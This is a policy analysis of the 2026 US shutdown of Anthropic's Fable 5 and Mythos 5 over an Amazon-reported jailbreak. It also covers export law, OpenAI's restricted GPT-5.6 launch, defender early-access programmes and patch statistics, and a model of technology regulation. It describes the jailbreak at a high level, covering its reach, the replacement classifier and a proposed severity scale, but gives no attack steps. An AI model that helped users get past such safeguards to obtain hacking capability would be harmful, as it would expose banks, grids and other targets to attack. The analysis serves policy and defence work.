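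If those results are right, the report did not show anyone gaining a skill that only Mythos had. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show that the technique would have failed on harder ones. Administration officials told Fox Business that the technique opened up the model's full hacking abilities, but they have not published evidence for this.

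The repair was fairly small. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards before Lutnick withdrew the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless programming requests than before.

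On the public evidence, Amazon's report was a good reason to pause Fable 5 for a few days while testers checked it, but a poor reason to keep it offline for 18. Officials could not have known on the first evening whether the jailbreak was narrow or would unlock everything. They could reverse a pause, but perhaps not the damage from a successful attack on a bank or power grid. Within days, though, testers could have given the same tasks to older models, and the results would have greatly weakened the case for keeping Fable 5 offline.

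The jailbreak is an even weaker reason for removing Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. An earlier dispute may explain this part of the order better. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Anthropic's previous Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. SK Telecom, believed to be the firm involved, says the suspicion is baseless. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

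Politics may also have influenced the decision. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials were worried about the capability as well as the company. Nobody outside the government can tell how much each motive mattered, partly because Commerce never published its reasons.

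A narrower order might have met the immediate danger. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to the older model while testers examined the report, leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. Export law isn't well suited to such an order, because Commerce can require a licence and attach conditions to it, but agreeing on sensible conditions takes longer than imposing the requirement.

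Officials and companies also had no common scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak on the following four points.

- How far it takes the user beyond what widely available tools can do.
- How many different kinds of attack it works for.
- How little effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
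- How easily other people can find or obtain it.

Such a scale would have helped in June, because Amazon's technique should have scored low on the first point if the comparison with other models was fair. A developer has an obvious interest in a low score for its own product, and a rival may want a high one, so CAISI would be a better judge than either if it could finish the tests within a day or two.

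### Is a prompt an export?

U.S. export law treats some transfers of technology inside the country as exports. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a French colleague at the next desk, the law deems this an export to France. The rule makes sense for source code because the colleague can take the knowledge home. The legal question in June was whether a foreigner who asks Fable 5 a question and reads the answer has similarly received the technology.

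Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case that giving foreign users access to Fable 5 is not an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights, design or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. When the user is abroad, the model likewise stays on its server and only text crosses the border.

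Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable 5's abilities without seeing its weights, through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which programmers can sometimes do with a lot of work. The regulations still exclude finished programs, known as object code, from the deemed export rule, so the essay argues that access to a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

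This argument is strong on the wording of the regulations but less convincing on their purpose. Export controls exist to keep military advantages from rivals, and a hostile intelligence service could use a model's hacking skill through an account without possessing the model.

Rozenshtein therefore separates three things that Commerce might control: the model's weights, particular answers, and access to the running model. Its authority is clearest over the weights, because they are the technology itself. But a limit on the weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them, perhaps including those needed to fix the problem. Commerce might also control particular answers, since the regulations cover "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items such as software for cyberattacks. Lutnick restricted access to the running model, where Commerce's authority is most doubtful.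 In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. Rozenshtein thinks it did so because the controls had not traditionally covered such use.

The letter's legal basis is also open to question. One regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he restricted all foreign nationals, including Canadian students. He also relied on a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, a power the department had never used before, according to an expert quoted by Reuters. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Herrera and Nolan also question whether the order could survive a First Amendment challenge, because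 earlier court decisions treated published computer code as protected speech.

Other laws might not have worked better. The Biden administration had created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. Treasury sanctions already cover some cloud services, but the sanctions statute forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order exceeded both the export and the sanctions statutes.

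The courts might well have limited the order to the weights, but that uncertainty did not slow the shutdown, because a company facing criminal penalties complies before it contests an order. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, before a court could decide much, so a future Commerce Secretary could send the same letter and face the same objections from a developer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that controlling access as well as models creates uncertainty for the cloud computing industry.

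The method might also be less effective next time. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that checked passports could obey the same order and keep serving tens of millions of people at home, any of whom could misuse the model. An open-weight model would be even harder to stop, because the export regulations exempt widely disseminated software and people abroad may have copied the weights before the order arrives.

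### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was almost ready when Anthropic's went offline. OpenAI had been showing it to the government for about a month. The Information reports that on 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a limited release. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

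OpenAI launched the model on 26 June for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected a gradual release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI wrote in its public announcement that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Altman told staff more bluntly that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

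OpenAI considered its case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). Commerce sent it no letter and threatened no penalties. Still, the company argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. OpenAI judged that the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. It accepted the limits as the fastest way to a broad release, which it got in July.

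For the government, the request worked better than the letter. OpenAI kept the model from the general public for a few weeks, while selected companies could use it and testing continued. Nobody lost a product they already depended on, and the government did not have to justify treating a prompt as an export. But the request came two weeks after the government had shut down OpenAI's main competitor, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have agreed without that example. The request also worked because officials already knew about the model, and they could not have made the same request about a capability they first learned of on launch day.

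### Has the United States created a licensing system?

In a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, and the state can punish it for going ahead without permission. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic needed permission to provide its two models to foreign users and could be punished for providing them without it. OpenAI needed permission in practice for GPT-5.6, but the state could not punish it for going ahead without permission, at least on paper. Conner calls the wider arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, even though Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licence.

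Officials have encouraged this reading. One told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that it could first make sure the security agencies were ready. A person familiar with the shutdown told Axios that its "ultimate effect" was that companies would not defy the White House afterwards. Anthropic's later behaviour fits that prediction. Lutnick's letter of 26 June recorded the company's promise to work with the government on protocols and releases. Anthropic also committed to giving officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to setting aside computing power for government testing.

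The opposing argument is that companies have always consulted governments about dangerous products. Anthropic had tested models with American agencies for nearly two years before the shutdown, and OpenAI had its own commercial reasons to cooperate. The administration also lifted its restrictions within weeks, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted permanent control. The testing framework that followed is formally voluntary.

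For large American companies, however, the arrangement probably has much the same effect as a licence. A developer that refuses a request now knows it may receive a letter the same evening and lose its newest product before any court can help. A small developer that officials have never contacted faces much less pressure. Neither can look up which capabilities will cause trouble, because the administration has still not released the framework it finished in August. That month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described further safety measures that officials and companies were preparing in secret, and lawmakers criticised the strategy as "ad-hoc".

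Influence over early access also gives officials power over competition. A bank that gets a new model a month before its rivals can repair its systems first and may also get better software sooner. In June Lutnick could add organisations to the list for Mythos 5, or remove them, without giving a reason. An organisation left out of early access under the executive order also has no published criteria to cite if it challenges the decision.

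Informal power has an advantage when nobody knows what capability will appear next. A law written for hacking skill would not cover an unexpected biological capability, whereas officials can call a company about anything. But they may also act on a rival's unverified claim or a political grudge. Rasser argues that in June, even if the government's technical case was sound, it had no trusted process for checking what Amazon reported and choosing a proportionate response. He proposes a new agency with emergency powers set out in law.

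In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, as part of a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The administration says it wanted Anthropic to fix Fable 5 rather than keep it offline. They disagree mainly about how much evidence officials need before they act and who should check it. A law could require the government to give the developer its evidence when it orders a pause, and to lift the pause after a few days unless independent testers confirm the danger. Officials could still act on the first evening, and the developer would know when to expect an answer.

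## Can defenders be given a head start?

A pause like the one in June 2026 delays the spread of a capability, but it protects people only if someone uses the time to build a defence. A model that can find and exploit software flaws can also help fix them. Staged access gives the model to selected users, usually defenders, before others get it. For software, this works in five steps.

1. The developer gives the model to a small group, who search important programs for flaws and keep the results private.
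2. Someone checks that each flaw is real and tells the program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code.
3. The maintainers write and release a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.
4. Users install the patch.
5. The developer opens the model to more people, normally with safeguards.

Nobody is safer until step 4. Step 3 even creates a new danger, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the software industry's usual response. Whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing the details, or until about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers release one sooner, so that users have time to update.

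### Glasswing, Daybreak and Gold Eagle

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners. It priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and committed $100 million in credits to cover the partners' use. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from sectors such as energy, water and healthcare, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a scheme for vetted security professionals and sorted users into three tiers of access.

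OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a combination of OpenAI's models and its Codex Security product, which organisations can use to review code, check patches and detect attacks. Security companies can now also build OpenAI's most capable cyber models into the services they sell. More than 30 open-source projects, including Python and curl, have joined an offshoot called Patch the Planet, which helps maintainers fix reported flaws. In September OpenAI added $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that run essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

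The American government has created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing of models, also told the Treasury to form a body that would stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank flaws, but gave no figures.

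A month later, experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive disagreed about its value. Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report on Fable 5, thought a clearinghouse that removed false and duplicate reports before they reached maintainers would be very useful. But she said the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives the reports had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, Corridor's chief security officer, said private industry was already doing the job well. Several experts objected to putting the Treasury in charge. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and maintainers had built trust with the Carnegie Mellon centre over decades and already worked with CISA.

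Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warns that a bank that reports its flaws to Gold Eagle could attract regulators' attention or be sued. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* says the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

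### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

The best results come from companies that repaired their own products. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Customers of another Anthropic tool, which runs on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. A company that owns the code can assign engineers to a flaw the day it learns of it.

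Open-source software is harder because volunteers maintain much of it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, those totals had risen to 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150. Some maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down.

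The security company VulnCheck reached a much lower figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which uses the public ledger where Anthropic lists some of its findings.

| Status in Anthropic's ledger, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
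| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Anthropic says its models have produced 37,966 findings, so most are not in the ledger yet. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why 217 and 629 can both be right. Anthropic has marked 217 entries as fixed, while maintainers have released repairs for 629 flaws, whether or not they answered the reports. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its article with an advertisement for its products.

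The difference between the two counts matters most for judging the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between early September and early November and called the numbers damning. Anthropic's broader count rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period, or roughly 25 a week. So repairs had not stalled, but they were far too slow for the number of reports.

Many of the reports were also poor. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are valid, but this figure covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms have checked, about 17% of the total. At maintainers' request, it has sent 3,225 others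 without that check, which saves its reviewers time but leaves the maintainers to do the checking.

Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched by May and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it about flaws it wouldn't describe. Anthropic answers that details would endanger people who have not yet updated. Its ledger partly meets the objection about trust with hashes, short codes calculated from the text of each finding. When Anthropic later publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company has not changed the text. But a hash cannot show that a finding is real or serious.

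### The PHP emergency

Staged access also depends on secrecy, which failed in October 2026 after security researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The researchers reported two critical flaws. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would find the flaws before websites could install a patch. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

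By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days is too short to call the response a success, since many websites update slowly. Still, the operators who limited access had some crude protection before they had a patch, though this somewhat inconvenienced their users.

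A rumour that a flaw exists is more useful to attackers than it used to be. Once they know which program to examine, they can have a model search it for the flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI can write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. Even in March 2026, before Glasswing, the security company Mandiant found that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits.

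The same problem makes a central store of unrepaired flaws dangerous. Moussouris asks why an intruder would attack a thousand software projects separately if one database held the flaws in all of them. Gold Eagle could reduce the risk by deleting technical details once the maintainers have them and by keeping the most serious reports out of the shared system.

### An illustration: which flaws to fix first

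Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders know of 5,000 flaws, maintainers fix 50 a week, and attackers will get an equally good model in 26 weeks. The maintainers will fix 1,300 flaws by then, about a quarter. If they work twice as fast, or have twice as long, they will fix 2,600, and nearly half will remain.

The total is a poor measure of safety, though, because most flaws are of little use to an attacker. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 flaws could lead to serious damage. If the maintainers take the reports in random order, 1,300 repairs will remove about 65 of those 250. If they could identify all 250 at the start, they would fix them in five weeks.

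No ranking is that good, so suppose the defenders list the 1,000 flaws that look worst, and the list includes 200 of the 250 dangerous ones. The maintainers fix everything on the list in 20 weeks. In the last six weeks they fix 300 other flaws, including, on average, about four more dangerous ones.

| Plan | Flaws fixed | Dangerous flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a week for 26 weeks, random order | 1,300 | 185 |
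| Twice the pace or twice the time, random order | 2,600 | 120 |
| 50 a week for 26 weeks, imperfect ranking | 1,300 | 46 |
| 50 a week for 26 weeks, perfect ranking | 1,300 | 0 |

Even the imperfect list works better than doubling the pace of fixes, and it costs much less than hiring twice as many engineers. The list also helps if the head start ends early. After ten weeks, maintainers following it would have fixed about 100 dangerous flaws, compared with 25 if they worked in random order. This example excludes new reports and assumes that every flaw takes the same amount of work to fix.

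Real attackers are selective too. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding and knew of attacks using only two of them. That share could grow as more attackers get better models, but it suggests that most of the backlog is not urgent. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

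However, ranking flaws by severity is difficult. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Defenders cannot use a label that covers nine in ten flaws to decide what to fix first. Low ratings can also mislead. Epoch AI notes that two Glasswing partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, saw Mythos Preview combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

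Maintainers know their code but often don't know who relies on it. The government knows more about which hospitals or power companies use a program and what foreign hackers are trying to reach. Gold Eagle could therefore probably do more good by ranking flaws than by collecting them.

### How long does the head start last?

The defenders' time runs out when attackers can use a model as good as theirs. Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the trend, which may have given Glasswing's partners longer than defenders will get next time. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6, which reportedly had similar skills, to its first customers only 80 days after Glasswing began. OpenAI also limited access at first, so the defenders kept their head start, but it now depended on two companies keeping their weights secure and their safeguards effective.

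Open-weight models take longer to catch up, and current estimates of the lag measure slightly different things. The table applies these estimates to the pace in the illustration and to the 23 patches a week that Anthropic's figures imply for open-source software.

| Estimate | Fixed at 50 a week | Fixed at 23 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Three months: Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in general | 650 | 300 |
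| Four to seven months: the British AI Security Institute's lag for cybersecurity, measured in July 2026 | 870 to 1,500 | 400 to 700 |
| Six to twelve months: Anthropic researchers' forecast in May 2026 for wide availability of Mythos-level models | 1,300 to 2,600 | 600 to 1,200 |

By 2 November, almost seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had not patched about 4,450 of the findings Anthropic had reported to them. Many of those were false alarms or minor flaws. But going by the British figures, open-source maintainers had by then used nearly all the time they could count on.

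Publishing a model's weights ends the head start permanently, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer of a closed model can still switch it off after a jailbreak, as Anthropic did in June, giving defenders a few more weeks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect officials judging an open model to assume that attackers will remove its safeguards, which may set a very high bar for release.

Open release also gives the model to defenders whom no company would have chosen as partners, and they can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. For a model with dangerous skills, the developer can get some of the benefits of both early access and open release by giving maintainers access several months before publishing the weights. The delay reduces the developer's lead over competitors, so it may agree to wait only if they do too.

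### Why biology takes longer

A head start is easiest to use in software. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, though that figure presumably excludes the many still unpatched. Users can then install the patch over the internet in minutes. But owners of some industrial equipment cannot safely change its software, so they have to protect it in other ways, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

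If a model instead learned to help people design pathogens, its early users would have nothing comparable to a software patch. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks might have been enough for companies defending their software against Mythos, but that vaccines, protective equipment and resilient infrastructure take much longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed exceptionally fast, were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, so a seven-month head start would have ended before anyone could use them. After authorisation, manufacturers still had to produce billions of doses.

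| Defence | Rough lead time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for a company's own software | Days to weeks | Engineers' time and testing |
| Patch for open-source software | Weeks to months | Volunteers' time and slow installation by users |
| Screening of DNA orders | Weeks to update an existing system; months or years to establish one | Agreement among suppliers on what to check |
| Stockpile of masks and other equipment | Months to years | Manufacturing and money |
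| New vaccine | About a year at best, usually many years | Trials and manufacturing |

The biological figures and the reasons for delay are rough judgments, and they vary widely between countries. Early access would still help somewhat in biology. Companies that make DNA to order could test whether a model can design a dangerous sequence that their screening would miss, and correct the screening before the public gets the model. But this helps only if suppliers already screen orders. A government that waits for the capability to appear before it pays for laboratories and stockpiles will probably finish them after the head start is over.

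### Do the chosen partners gain an unfair advantage?

Organisations that get early access to a powerful model can use it for their own benefit as well as to repair software that everyone shares. At one bank in the Glasswing programme, Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. This was a good use of the model, but it benefited that bank and its customer, and competitors outside the programme had no such help. The largest companies are also the most likely to be chosen for early access, because they run the most important systems.

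Supporters of the arrangement can reply that the first partners make software their competitors also depend on. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who uses it becomes safer, including people at organisations that Anthropic turned away. Giving the model to everyone at once would be fairer in one sense, but attackers would get it at the same time as defenders.

The reply is strong for companies that maintain widely used software and weaker for those that only protect their own networks. For the second group, the best remedy is to give smaller organisations access quickly and help them pay for it. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026)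 reports that OpenAI wants defenders to use the $1 billion it has committed within six months and gives priority to those with few resources.

There are obstacles besides money. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that when the White House held up wider access to Mythos, officials partly blamed a shortage of computing power. A small hospital may also have nobody who can act on a list of flaws. Each new partner gives intruders another place to steal access from, so a developer has to weigh fairness against the risk of ending the head start early. It could at least restrict the first partners to security work, publish its reasons for choosing them and set a date for admitting others. Publishing the reasons is more important because the government influences the choice.

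### Would a government rather keep the flaws?

Intelligence agencies use software flaws to spy, and a patch can cut off a source of intelligence. The NSA takes part in the clearinghouse and, under the order, can examine the models that developers volunteer before the developers' partners get them. It could find a software flaw during that time and tell nobody. No public evidence shows that it has done this, but outsiders would be unlikely to know.

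The usual defence of keeping a flaw secret, that nobody else is likely to find it, was always doubtful, and AI has weakened it further. Anthropic has marked 1,654 of its findings as duplicates, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. People who search the same code with similar models will often find the same flaws, so an agency that keeps one secret is relying on foreign agencies and criminals not having looked.

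A government cannot stop most repairs by staying silent, because Anthropic and independent researchers report flaws directly to maintainers. The concern is greatest for flaws that only the government has seen, either in its own early tests or in reports that a company sends to Gold Eagle alone. It would help to require Gold Eagle to report every confirmed flaw to the maintainers within a week. Any exception could require approval from an official outside the intelligence agencies and a report to Congress. An agency could still argue for keeping a particular flaw secret, but it could not do so simply by leaving the report unanswered.

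## What should a regulator do when the developer learns first?

Early access helps defenders once a developer has found a dangerous capability. Until then, the developer must keep deciding whether to continue building. It normally learns about the technology's benefits and harms before officials do, and disclosure requirements only partly close that gap. Because it earns most of the profit and bears only part of the harm, it may continue when society would want it to stop.

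Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analyse this problem mathematically in *Robust Technology Regulation*. They look for a rule that works tolerably well even if the regulator has no idea what the developer will find out.

### The model step by step

1. A technology is either beneficial or harmful. Nobody knows which, but the regulator and the developer start with the same estimate of the probability that it is beneficial.
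2. The regulator announces a rule, which sets the tax the developer will owe at each level of development. A negative tax is a subsidy, and an unlimited tax is a ban.
3. The developer raises the level bit by bit and cannot lower it again. The level could stand for the amount of research or for how widely people use the technology. A higher level does more good if the technology is beneficial and more harm if it isn't.
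4. Along the way, the developer learns at least as much as the regulator. Its extra evidence may be strong, weak or non-existent, and the regulator doesn't know which.
5. The developer decides when to stop.

The developer is more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because other people would suffer much of the harm or because it is racing its competitors. The regulator doesn't know how large this difference is.

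The regulator therefore judges each rule by its worst case. For each possible rule, it works out the lowest expected benefit to society across everything the developer might learn and every attitude to risk it might have. It then picks the rule whose lowest figure is highest. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the following rule achieves this, where *T* is the tax, *l* is the level of development and *K* is a limit:

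*T*(*l*) = 0 if *l* ≤ *K*, and *T*(*l*) = ∞ if *l* > *K*

The developer pays nothing extra for continuing up to the limit *K*, and then it must stop. *K* is the point at which the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself, using only its own information.

The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator choosing the stopping point itself, because the developer might learn nothing beyond what the regulator knows. Second, the limit does guarantee a result at least that good. If the developer goes to *K*, society gets what the regulator planned for. If the developer stops earlier, it has seen bad news, and news bad enough to stop a risk-taking developer would also have stopped a cautious regulator.

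The regulator does not tax the developer below the limit because a tax could make the developer abandon a good technology too soon. A subsidy for reaching the limit would keep the same worst-case guarantee, but it would tempt the developer to ignore bad news along the way.

### An illustration with ten units

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Koh and Sanguanmoo. Suppose a developer can build up to ten units of a technology that has a 0.8 probability of being safe. If it is safe, each unit is worth +2 to society. If it is harmful, unit *n* is worth −2*n*, so the first unit does 2 of damage and the tenth does 20. The developer gains 1 per unit if the technology is safe and loses only 0.5 per unit if it is harmful.

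Without any news, the developer expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 from every unit, so it builds all ten. The expected value to society of unit *n* is 1.6 − 0.4*n*, which is positive for the first three units, zero for the fourth and negative after that. The expected total for society is −6 if the developer builds all ten units and +2.4 if a regulator limits it to four.

Now suppose the developer learns for certain, before building, whether the technology is safe. If it is harmful, the developer builds nothing. If it is safe, the developer builds all ten units, worth 20, so society's expected gain is 0.8 × 20 = 16. A limit of four units would cut this to 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

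The limit therefore leaves society 8.4 better off when the developer learns nothing and 9.6 worse off when the developer learns everything at the start. If those are the only two possibilities, the limit benefits society on average as long as the chance that the developer learns everything at the start is below about 47%. A regulator that has good reason to expect the developer to find out in time should not impose it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule is for a regulator that cannot estimate that chance, or that cares much more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average.

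### Why slight optimism is dangerous

Economists often prefer taxes to limits, because a developer with strong evidence of safety can pay the tax and carry on. In the illustration, if there were no news, a tax of 0.71 on each unit after the fourth would have the same effect as the limit, because the developer expects to gain only 0.70 from the fifth unit and would stop at four.

But suppose the developer runs a safety test after four units, and the test detects one in five harmful technologies and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the developer's estimate that the technology is safe rises from 80% to about 83%. It then expects to gain 0.75 from each further unit, so it pays the tax and builds all ten. At 83%, society only breaks even on the fifth unit and expects to lose on each later one. The table gives society's expected gain under each rule, excluding the tax because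 the government can return the money.

| What the developer learns | No rule | Tax after four units | Limit of four units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| The result of a weak test after four units | −2.4 | −2.4 | +2.4 |
| The truth, before it starts | +16 | +16 | +6.4 |

Under the tax, giving the developer a little information is worse than giving it none. A test that detected only one in twenty harmful technologies would have an expected result of −5.1, because passing it would reassure the developer just enough to continue, and the test would hardly ever lead the developer to stop.

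In the pattern Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", the developer either gets conclusive bad news or, as long as none comes, grows just confident enough to continue. They prove that this is the worst case for a broad class of rules. It is also a natural way to learn about rare disasters, since every month without one is mildly reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6's poor record at writing exploits could have reassured people in the same way shortly before Mythos Preview appeared.

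A regulator that knew the developer's profits exactly could design a better tax that rose with each unit. But the regulator could easily get the profits wrong. If the developer gained 1.1 per safe unit instead of 1, it would pay the tax of 0.71 without any evidence, and society would be back at −6.

The possible loss also grows with the amount the developer can build. If the developer could build twenty units instead of ten, having no rule would yield −52 when there was no news, while a limit of four would still yield +2.4. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the possible harm keeps growing faster than the possible benefit, the worst-case loss without a hard limit is unbounded. Where the benefits and harms are of similar size, a tax is much less dangerous and the case for a hard limit is weaker.

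### When the limit should move

A limit of four is right only while the regulator thinks the technology is 80% likely to be safe. If *p* is that probability, unit *n* is worth building when *n* is no more than *p*/(1 − *p*). At 75% the limit is three, at 90% it is nine, and at 91% the developer can build all ten. The regulator should also set a slightly higher limit if it would learn something from building the next unit.

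Moving the limit recovers much of the gain lost by imposing it. If the developer knows from the start that the technology is safe and can prove it, the regulator can lift the limit, and society's expected gain rises from 6.4 back to 16. The regulator needs proof because any developer that wants to continue will say it is confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that asking the developer what it believes cannot improve the guarantee. A regulator gains more from evidence it can check, such as a test that its own staff can repeat.

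When a developer reaches the limit and asks for more, the regulator should also keep to the rule until its own evidence changes, because it cannot tell whether the developer has strong evidence or is only weakly optimistic.

Drug trials work in much the same way. A company tests a new drug on progressively larger groups and can give up at any time, and the regulator can refuse to let it start the next phase. Financial regulators use "sandboxes", in which firms try new products under lighter rules but with limits on time, customers or deposits. More than 50 jurisdictions had one by 2020. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the legal scholar Hilary Allen's complaint that some regulators became cheerleaders for the firms they had admitted. In the model, such support acts as a subsidy and makes firms less responsive to bad news.

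### Should society adopt a risky technology slowly?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines when to adopt a new technology, which a limit on the amount of development does not address. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. Society should therefore adopt the technology first where the possible damage is smallest and extend it to other sectors as confidence grows.

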